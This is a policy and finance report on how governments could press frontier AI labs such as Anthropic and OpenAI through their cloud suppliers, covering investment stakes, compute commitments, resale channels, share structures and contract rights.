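# Cloud companies as a channel for government pressure on AI labs' safety decisions

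## What would it mean for a government to press an AI lab through its cloud provider?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Training these models and running them for customers takes very large numbers of specialised chips working in parallel, along with the buildings, cooling, networking and electricity to support them. The industry calls all of this "compute". The leading labs rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds and are called hyperscalers. Smaller or newer suppliers include Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

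Cloud companies need things from governments, such as public contracts, permits for new data centres, export licences and merger approvals. A government that wants a lab to change a decision can therefore press the lab directly or press the cloud company whose machines the lab uses. The indirect route works only if several conditions hold, and these depend on the particular company and contract.

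### Labs, cloud companies and safety decisions

Labs rent computing power mainly to save time and money. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, describes how cloud customers can assemble in seconds infrastructure that might otherwise take months to build. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that training a single model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in the following two years. Few young companies can build data centres on that scale from their own funds. Labs also had to rent if they wanted to use the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because at the time of the study each company's chips were available only through its own cloud.

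Cloud companies usually have other ties to the AI labs they supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in these labs, compete with them by developing their own AI models, and sell the labs' models to their own cloud customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon and Google, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Google owns Google DeepMind, so pressure on Google reaches that lab through ordinary management. The question of what a supplier can make a customer do hardly arises there, but it does for Anthropic and OpenAI.

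Here, a safety decision means a lab's choice about whether to release, delay or withdraw a model, which safeguards to build into it, or which uses to forbid. For example, Anthropic made a decision about release with its Mythos model, which is good at finding security flaws in software. According to Mike Masnick's June 2026 account on the news site Techdirt, the company at first offered Mythos only to a set group of organisations that could use it to patch their systems. When it later offered a related model, Fable 5, to everyone, it made a decision about safeguards by adding guardrails that hand suspicious requests to an earlier model. Decisions about forbidden uses usually appear in a company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its service.

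Many of a lab's choices fall outside the definition even when their effects look similar. For example, a lab that postpones a release because it is short of chips has not made a safety decision. The case is different if a supplier is withholding chips until the lab changes its safeguards, though an outsider may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Whose pressure, and by what route

Direct pressure is when a government acts on the lab itself, through an order, a contract, a law or a threat. Indirect pressure is when it acts through a supplier, an investor or a reseller. A commercial partner can also press a lab entirely for its own reasons. It may want a model sooner because customers are asking for it, or want stricter safeguards to protect its reputation. Such pressure shows how much influence a partner has, but it isn't evidence of state influence, because no government is involved.

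In practice, government pressure can be hard to distinguish from a cloud company's own initiative. A cloud company may press a lab without any official asking it to, because it expects this to please the people who award contracts. The government then influences the lab without doing anything that a court or a journalist could point to. A claim of indirect pressure should rest on some evidence of the motive, such as messages between the companies or a change of position soon after a meeting with officials. Timing alone is weak evidence, since large cloud companies meet officials all the time.

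### Five conditions

Leverage, in the sense used here, is the ability to change another party's decision by controlling something that party needs. For a government to move a lab by way of a cloud company, leverage has to work twice over:

1. The government has a hold on the cloud company.
2. The cloud company has a hold on the lab.
3. The cloud company is willing to use it.
4. The lab cannot replace the supplier in time.
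5. The lab's decision changes as a result.

The pressure would succeed only if all five conditions were true in the same dispute, so success is less likely than any one condition alone. If each condition had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it (a made-up figure), the pressure would succeed about one time in three.

Suppose a lab called Alder forbids customers to use its model to track people in crowds by their faces, and the interior ministry wants the ban lifted. Alder rents four fifths of its compute from a cloud company called Brandt, which is bidding for a large ministry contract. An official tells Brandt that Alder's ban is a problem for the bid. Brandt then tells Alder that it will not renew Alder's chip lease, which expires in ninety days, unless Alder lifts the ban. No other supplier will have enough free chips until next year, so Alder lifts it.

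The ban would survive if any one of several facts were different. If an independent board awards the contract on price alone, the official has nothing to offer or withhold, and Brandt can ignore the message. If Alder's lease has six years to run and lets Brandt stop the service only for unpaid bills, Brandt has nothing to threaten Alder with. Brandt might have a credible threat but decide against using it because Alder's rent is worth several times the ministry contract. A competitor might have idle chips of the same make, so that Alder can move in sixty days. Or Alder might have nowhere to go and still accept a year of slow service rather than lift the ban. The ministry would then have done Alder real damage without changing Alder's policy.

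A cloud company can own a large stake in an AI lab without getting votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of stock held mainly by "strategic business partners" that carries no votes except where the law requires them. But FTC staff found that partners had rights to be consulted, or some degree of control or exclusivity. These rights varied between partnerships, so a cloud company's influence over a lab depends on the terms of their agreement.

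Long contracts make a lab and its cloud suppliers depend on each other. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay for even if its customers use little. A commitment that large limits the lab's freedom to leave. The cloud companies are also counting on the income, so a supplier that cut off the lab to please an official would risk its own revenue and the value of any shares it held in the lab. A threat to cut off service may therefore not be credible, but it can work without being carried out if the lab believes that it might be.

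The most important part of the fourth condition is "in time". The FTC's staff described both contractual and technical obstacles to switching. Some of the technical ones come from software, since programs written for one kind of AI chip do not necessarily run on another, and Nvidia's widely used CUDA platform works only with Nvidia's chips. A lab that already uses several clouds and several kinds of chip has done part of the work of switching in advance. Labs are also looking for ways to get computing capacity without going through the cloud companies. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early discussions about leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, directly from a data-centre developer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic means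 to set up its own data centres. Capacity that comes into service in two years doesn't help against a supplier's threat that takes effect next month, though it does weaken later threats.

The fifth condition, that the supplier's pressure caused the lab to change its policy, is the hardest to establish. A lab that changes a policy after a supplier complains may have been about to change it anyway, or may have been responding to a direct threat that arrived the same week. Establishing the cause requires knowing what the lab would have done without the supplier's pressure, and outsiders rarely have the documents to determine that.

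### Conduit, informant, buffer

In the invented case, Brandt was a conduit, passing the government's pressure on to the lab. A cloud company can also be an informant, giving officials information that prompts them to act, or a buffer, shielding the lab from them. A buffer might decline to pass on a demand, keep the service running while the lab and the government argue, or support the lab in court. The same company could both inform on a lab and shield it at different times.

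The five conditions apply to a cloud company acting as a conduit for government pressure. To act as an informant, it only needs to know something officials would want to hear, and the officials need some power over the lab. The company needs no leverage of its own, so having another supplier ready doesn't protect the lab. The FTC's staff found that cloud companies' partnerships with labs could give them information about a lab's development methods, finances and customer usage that outsiders don't have. An investor or customer can also test a model and report what it finds. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models after the US government put export controls on them. By Masnick's account, Amazon had prompted the government's action by reporting a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but the government put pressure on Anthropic directly.

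Some years earlier, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) had worked out a general version of these ideas in *Weaponized Interdependence*, drawing on banking and the internet. They observe that economic networks tend to grow unevenly. Businesses connect to whichever node already has the most connections, because that is cheap and convenient, and before long most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with authority over these hubs can use them against others, even though nobody built them for that purpose. Farrell and Newman call this weaponised interdependence.

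They distinguish two effects. In the "chokepoint effect", a state limits or penalises other parties' use of a hub, which hurts them because the hub is hard to avoid. In the "panopticon effect", a state collects the information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre can watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect corresponds to the conduit and the panopticon effect to the informant. Neither corresponds to the buffer. The closest parallel in the article is the limit that a state's own laws place on the state, such as the European privacy rules that restrict how much data internet companies may collect or store.

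Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States, acting with its allies, could both obtain information from SWIFT and have other parties cut off from it. With internet communications, it could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they shut another country out. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and suitable legal and regulatory institutions at home. These two requirements are a more precise version of the first of the five conditions.

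Farrell and Newman's theory applies only partly here. They were writing about states coercing other states and foreign parties, whereas a US lab under pressure from the US government can go to a US court. They also exclude goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network, and compute only partly fits that description. Few companies can supply it on the scale a frontier lab needs, but labs don't have to share a cloud the way banks have to share a messaging system. A cloud provider resembles a hub less when more of its competitors have spare capacity.

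*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for legal duties on compute providers to secure AI systems, keep records that policymakers can see, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules against those who break them. Record keeping and verification are close to the informant's role, and enforcement is close to the conduit's, but these would be open legal duties rather than responses to private pressure from an official. The paper's case study was a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

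### Loosening and tightening

A government can press a lab to loosen its restrictions by releasing a model earlier, weakening safeguards or forbidding fewer uses. One example is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. A government can also press for tighter restrictions, as with the export controls of June 2026.

A cloud company can restrict access to a model more easily than it can loosen the lab's safeguards. If officials want a model off the market, a company that hosts or resells it can stop doing so, which makes the model unavailable through that company whatever the lab decides. But the company ordinarily cannot lift a lab's ban on some use of the model. It can only make refusal expensive for the lab and wait for the lab to change its mind. The exception is a partner whose contract gives it rights to the model itself, which might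 offer the model on looser terms of its own. So evidence that a government can get a model withdrawn through a supplier does not show that it could get a safeguard removed that way.

Pressure to tighten safeguards and pressure to loosen them also need separate judgement on their merits. Tightening may not be the safer direction. Organisations were using Mythos to find and close holes in their own software, and taking such a tool away from defenders weakens security, which has to be weighed against the misuse it prevents. Loosening can be reasonable where a safeguard blocks legitimate work and prevents little harm. Approving of the result also does not settle whether the method was acceptable. A published rule that a lab can challenge in court and a hint to its cloud provider may produce the same change in a usage policy, but someone who welcomes the hint when it makes models stricter will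 have little ground for complaint when the next official uses one to make them laxer. Masnick made a similar complaint about the investors who had warned that the Biden administration would shut down powerful AI models and then cheered when the Trump administration did so.

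## How much do the labs depend on cloud companies for money, computing and sales?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent labs, depend on cloud companies above all for computing. Anthropic also makes nearly half its sales through them. It needs their money less than it used to, because it now holds large cash reserves and earns more than it spends on computing.

Anthropic has disclosed far more about its ties to cloud companies than the other labs have. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and raised several of the figures in amendments over the following weeks. Until then, outsiders had to piece these ties together from other companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 US securities filings between January and mid-July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of them by Anthropic. OpenAI has no public filing, so its figures come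 from announcements, press reports and trackers. Google and SpaceX own their labs outright.

### The main ties

The table below shows the largest ties. "At least" marks a minimum the lab has promised to pay, and "up to" marks a maximum it may never reach, so the commitments cannot simply be added together. A dash means there is no such tie or the sources give no figure.

| Lab and partner | Money invested | Share held | Compute committed | Chips supplied | Resale channel |
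|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic – Amazon | $18bn, up to $15bn more | 14.7% | At least $110.0bn to 2036 | Amazon Trainium | Amazon Bedrock |
| Anthropic – Google | About $10bn in 2026 plus earlier sums, up to $20bn more | 13.7% | At least $121.3bn to 2033 | Google TPU | Google Vertex AI |
| Anthropic – Broadcom | Up to $42bn in notes that cover rent | – | Equipment lease | Google TPU | – |
| Anthropic – Microsoft | Up to $5bn | – | At least $44.9bn to 2033 | Nvidia | Microsoft Foundry |
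| Anthropic – Nvidia | Up to $10bn | – | – | Nvidia, through cloud companies | – |
| Anthropic – SpaceX | – | – | Up to $120.5bn to 2029 | Nvidia | – |
| OpenAI – Microsoft | About $13bn | About 27% in October 2025 | $250bn | Mainly Nvidia | Microsoft Foundry |
| OpenAI – Oracle | – | – | About $300bn | Mainly Nvidia | – |
| OpenAI – Amazon | Up to $50bn | – | About $138bn | Trainium, Nvidia | Amazon Bedrock |
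| OpenAI – CoreWeave | – | – | Up to $22.4bn | Nvidia | – |
| Google DeepMind – Google | Owned by Google | 100% | Internal | Google TPU | Google Vertex AI |
| SpaceXAI – SpaceX | Owned by SpaceX | 100% | Internal | Nvidia | – |

Trainium and the TPU (tensor processing unit) are AI chips that Amazon and Google, respectively, designed for their own data centres. Broadcom, a chip company, helps make the TPU. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, trains the Grok models.

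*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for the minimum payments to the three hyperscalers, taken from the amended filing of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the SpaceX contracts and the further financing from Google and Amazon. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind, 2026) gives the sums from Microsoft and Nvidia, and *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Amazon's $18 billion.

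Amazon is projected to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's November listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's projected stake is above the 12% ownership cap in its agreement, but Amazon can waive the cap.

The figures for OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft and Oracle come from a tracker of signed contracts in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The tracker puts Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, which matches the two contracts Amazon and OpenAI announced, for $38 billion in November 2025 and another $100 billion in February 2026. The other OpenAI figures come from company announcements in 2025 and early 2026. Later funding rounds may have reduced Microsoft's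 27% stake in OpenAI.

### Money

Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its November listing raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, as Zinner notes, so investors were in effect paying its cloud bills. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about 58% of its revenue on computing. If Amazon or Google now refused to invest more, Anthropic could still pay what it owes for some time.

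Anthropic may need outside money again later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion of its computing commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But if revenue stopped growing, these payments would exceed it by about $160 billion in total by the end of 2030, roughly three quarters of the cash Anthropic had after the listing. Salaries and other costs would add to that shortfall.

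OpenAI relied much more on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors cites accounts, obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. OpenAI needed outside money to cover the gap, and its investors include companies that also sell it computing.

### Circular finance

When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money can come back as payment for what it supplies, an arrangement people call circular finance. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from it. The cash returns as fees over the life of the contract. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and still owns the shares. If the chips, buildings and power cost it $6 billion (a made-up figure), it has bought a $10 billion stake for $6 billion. The lab has paid for its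 computing with its own shares.

Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure runs largely on Nvidia chips, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to Nvidia through Microsoft's chip orders.

Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic's computing capacity under their contracts reaches agreed milestones. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

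Broadcom's arrangement is the most circular. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. The agreement rules out any cash payment to Anthropic, so Broadcom's investment consists entirely of uncollected rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

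Amazon's past and promised investments in Anthropic total $33 billion, or 30% of the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon. The $30 billion that Google invested or promised in 2026 is about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic must spend with Google. Most of the money for these contracts has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Critics of the AI boom often argue that circular deals, in which a cloud company invests in a lab that buys its computing, make demand for computing look larger than it is. Only a weak version of that claim holds for Anthropic in 2026. The criticism fits 2025 better, when Anthropic's revenue did not cover its computing bill.

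Circular finance also links several kinds of dependence. If Amazon delivered capacity late, Anthropic would reach its milestones late and receive the money tied to them late. Part of Google's further $20 billion depends on revenue targets, and Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, and it now has enough cash that a deferral would do little harm. A younger lab with a few months of cash would be far worse off under the same terms.

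### Computing

Anthropic's total commitments have risen with each version of its filing, from roughly $800 billion in October, by Mowshowitz's count, to $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, with payments running to 2045. Other totals are smaller because they include fewer commitments. Kahn's figure of at least $475 billion covers cloud purchases but not chip leases, and AIStockWire's $671.5 billion counts signed contracts for computing power.

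The three hyperscalers' guaranteed minimums make up only 31% of the 2 November total. Much of the rest is for leases. Forlini reported $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the machines inside. Anthropic's purchases from smaller suppliers include $11.6 billion from Akamai over seven years and a reported $6.8 billion from CoreWeave.

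Anthropic depends more on the cloud companies today than the long-run total suggests, because leased data centres take time to build. In its funding statement of May 2026, Anthropic still called Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner". It also announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. By comparison, the Kentucky data centre that Anthropic leased from TeraWulf in July 2026 will supply about 0.4 gigawatts when it opens in late 2027 or early 2028.

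Anthropic also depends on Google beyond their cloud contract. It expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, some from Google and some from other providers. A separate financing company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Google slowed the supply of TPUs, several other suppliers would also have less capacity to offer Anthropic.

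Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers, which need chips for their own AI products, may "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. Suppliers also face ordinary delays. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Nothing suggests a political motive for that delay, but a supplier that wanted to put quiet pressure on a lab could give the same explanation.

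OpenAI used to depend on a single supplier, Microsoft, which in 2025 received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving its customers) and close to half of all its spending. OpenAI's newer contracts spread the risk more widely, but three companies still account for almost all of the $730.4 billion in commitments that AIStockWire attributes to it. Oracle has about 41%, Microsoft 34% and Amazon 19%. Anthropic's commitments are less concentrated, with no single cloud contract above a fifth of its total on the same tracker.

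Google DeepMind gets its computing from its parent company, Google, which designs its own chips, owns its data centres and sells the Gemini models through its own cloud. Google decides how to divide the chips between the lab, its other products and paying customers such as Anthropic. SpaceXAI is in much the same position, since SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres where it trains Grok. No outside supplier can cut these labs off to please a government, but the labs also have no separate shareholders or board to resist a parent company that wants to give in to government pressure.

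SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is odd because SpaceX is renting a large amount of computing to a direct competitor of its own lab. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month.

### Sales

A bank that uses Amazon's cloud can switch on Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, and pay for them on its existing bill. Google and Microsoft offer Claude the same way.

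Anthropic's sales through cloud companies have grown much faster than its direct sales. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relays figures from a confidential draft of the company's prospectus that Reuters obtained. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue, or about $7.8 billion.

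The exact share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud companies depends on how it counts those sales. Anthropic counts the full price a customer pays as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut, about 16 cents on the dollar, as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic excluded the $351 million that Amazon and Google kept in 2025, the share of its revenue from sales through them would fall only from 47% to about 43%.

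The cloud companies also collect some customers' payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay in collecting payments could hurt its cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and terms.

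If Amazon closed its channel, some of Anthropic's customers there would sign up with Anthropic directly or buy through Google or Microsoft. Others would stay with Amazon and switch to a competing model, because their data and purchasing approvals are already there. The split is unknown, so the 48% is the most Anthropic could lose if all the marketplaces closed, and the loss from any one of them would be smaller. Even a partial loss would quickly strain Anthropic's finances, because Kahn found that most of its customers can leave at short notice, while its computing bill is largely fixed.

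OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show much less revenue from partners than Anthropic has. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million, about 2% of its revenue, and the Japanese investor SoftBank paid $867 million. The comparison is rough because the two labs count sales through partners differently.

### What the cloud companies stand to lose

The cloud companies have come to depend on the labs too. Some of the evidence is in their order backlogs, the value of what customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. Investors watch backlogs closely for signs of whether the companies will earn back their spending on data centres.

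Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that. Adding OpenAI's contracts would bring the two labs' share to about 43%, if Amazon counts both in full. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. AIStockWire attributes roughly $300 billion to Oracle, all of it from OpenAI.

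*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to that supplier's current total revenue. The contract equaled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It equaled 39% each for Broadcom and Akamai, and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young cloud company, the contract was worth about 23 times its revenue.

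The hyperscalers could survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but some of the smaller suppliers might not. If Nscale cut Anthropic off at an official's request, it would give up most of its future business. Microsoft would lose about 2% of its revenue by doing the same, and it could probably rent the chips to other customers while demand is high.

Amazon and Google have more at stake as shareholders. Amazon has put $18 billion into Anthropic and now values its holding at $238.7 billion. A 10% fall in that value would cost it about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to it. Gains on the holding have also raised Amazon's reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion increase in the value of its private holdings, mainly from Anthropic stock. Alphabet attributes its own recent gains largely to one private company, which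 it does not name.

Amazon could put pressure on Anthropic in ways that would hurt its own business much less than cutting Anthropic off, for instance by delivering capacity a few months late or promoting a competing model on Bedrock. If a cloud company does press a lab, small measures like these seem more likely than a cutoff, and they would be harder for outsiders to detect.

### How much computing would a lab lose?

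To estimate roughly how much a lab could lose if one supplier stopped serving it, suppose SpaceX gives Anthropic notice in spring 2027. SpaceX's contracts allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early that year, though SpaceX has given no sign that it intends to leave.

**Assumption 1 is that SpaceX supplies 35% of Anthropic's computing.** At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. Its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total about $2.9 billion a month if spread evenly. SpaceX would therefore receive just over half of the combined amount. Its true share of Anthropic's computing is probably lower, because Anthropic may spend more than the minimums and also uses other suppliers. The 35% is a guess that allows for this.

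**Assumption 2 is that Anthropic replaces a third of the lost capacity before the 90 days run out.** It has some experience of buying computing at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing bill. Anthropic said this cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

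**Assumption 3 is that the rest arrives evenly over the following twelve months.** A supplier with finished data centres can deliver faster. SpaceX signed its contracts with Anthropic between May and October 2026 and expected to deliver everything by December. New buildings take longer, and the TeraWulf site will open about a year and a half after Anthropic signed the lease.

**Assumption 4: Anthropic's other capacity stays the same throughout.** In reality it would probably grow.

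When SpaceX's service stops, Anthropic is short about 23% of its computing (two thirds of 35%). The shortage shrinks steadily to zero over a year, averaging a little under 12%, so Anthropic loses the equivalent of 1.4 months of its normal computing.

The answer changes a great deal with the speed of replacement:

| Case | Shortage when service stops | Total loss, in months of normal computing |
|---|---|---|
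| Other suppliers have enough idle chips | None | 0 |
| A third replaced at once, the rest over a year | 23% | 1.4 |
| Nothing until new data centres open, 18 months after notice | 35% | 5.3 |

In the first case, Anthropic only pays more. If emergency capacity cost 50% more than SpaceX's (a hypothetical premium), replacing all of SpaceX's capacity would add about $1.6 billion a month. Anthropic could afford that for a long time. In the middle case, it could probably keep serving its customers by training new models more slowly. The last case would set its research back badly while its competitors were expanding, and its managers would have a strong reason to look for a compromise.

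The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's other suppliers are free to help. That is reasonable if SpaceX is acting for its own commercial reasons. But if a government is behind the move, it could pressure Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the same time, and Anthropic could then make little use of idle chips in their data centres.

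## What say do investment and cloud contracts give a partner over a lab's decisions?

A contract can give a partner formal control over a matter, which means the partner can decide it without the lab's agreement. For example, a shareholder with most of the votes can replace the directors. A partner without formal control has only bargaining power, so it can make the lab worse off for choosing an option but can't make the choice itself.

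Most of these contracts are confidential, but in January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to show it theirs. Its staff then studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The documents run only to September 2024, and the terms have changed substantially since.

To protect trade secrets, the staff rarely named the partnership behind a finding, and they blacked out parts of the published text. In one important sentence, they report that a partnership gave the cloud company input, but the subject of that input is blacked out. It could be the wording of a joint advertisement or the timing of a model release. Other blacked-out passages cover how partners share revenue and what one company wrote about possibly buying its partner.

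### Votes

Amazon and Google cannot elect Anthropic's directors because their Class N shares carry votes only where the law requires them. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally lets holders of a class of shares vote on a change that would damage that class's rights. Amazon could use such a vote to protect its shares, but not to speed up or stop a model's release.

Two special shares carry most of the control over Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one of them, the single Class F share, through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if the holding company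 has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board and has no expiry date. Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. Four of its five seats had occupants in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
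- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks better suited to good governance than to AI safety. This raises doubt about how well the trust would protect a safety decision, but it doesn't give the cloud companies any more say, because the people who could overrule the trust all work at Anthropic.

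Amazon and Google would gain little influence even if they had votes. EconoTimes puts their combined stake at about 28.4% after the listing. All the ordinary voting shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, so 28.4% of that would be about 14% of the total. Class N shares become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Anthropic's share structure gives Amazon no way to fill a board seat, though some press accounts say it has one. The trust chooses the majority of directors, and the founders can outvote everyone else on the rest. Someone from Amazon could join only if the trust or the founders chose them. News reports in March 2024, when Amazon completed its first investment, also said it would not have a seat.

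Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose stated in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds could cite that duty if investors complained.

OpenAI's structure is different but has a similar result. Microsoft's stake gives it no power to choose the board of the operating company, which a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

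A cloud company could get control of a lab by buying it outright. The FTC's staff found that some of the companies had recognised this possibility and that others were less keen. A buyer of Anthropic would need the founders' votes.

### Observers, consultation and consent

A board observer attends meetings and usually sees the papers, but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024, when it gave up the seat under scrutiny from competition authorities. A spokesperson told reporters afterwards that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders to strengthen collaboration on safety and security. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

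FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and that at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Neither right lets a partner block a decision, but advance notice gives it time to object before a release, when changing course is easier for the lab. With advance notice, a cloud company could also act as an informant, telling officials about a decision before the public knows.

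A consent right is stronger because it lets an investor block certain decisions. Investors in young companies commonly have such rights over matters like a sale of the business or a new class of shares. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for its 2025 restructuring, and the two negotiated for months. Microsoft's consent concerned OpenAI's legal structure, but Microsoft could ask for almost anything in return, and the final deal included a longer licence to OpenAI's technology. A partner could likewise use a consent right over corporate matters to bargain about a safety policy.

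There is no public evidence that a cloud company has a consent right over a model release or a usage policy. The redactions in the FTC report leave only a little room for doubt, since the staff described the partner's right as "input".

### Exclusivity and the order of release

An exclusivity clause makes a lab buy computing from one supplier, or sell through one. It removes the alternatives a lab would turn to in a dispute, though it gives the supplier no authority over safeguards. Leaving a supplier can also take a long time after the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and the FTC's staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that it was still moving 17 months later.

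Microsoft's exclusivity weakened in stages:

| Date | OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes the exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | The companies reaffirm this |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply it |
| October 2025 | Microsoft loses that right of first refusal, but developers' access to OpenAI's models stays mostly on Azure |
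| April 2026 | OpenAI may serve all its products through any cloud |

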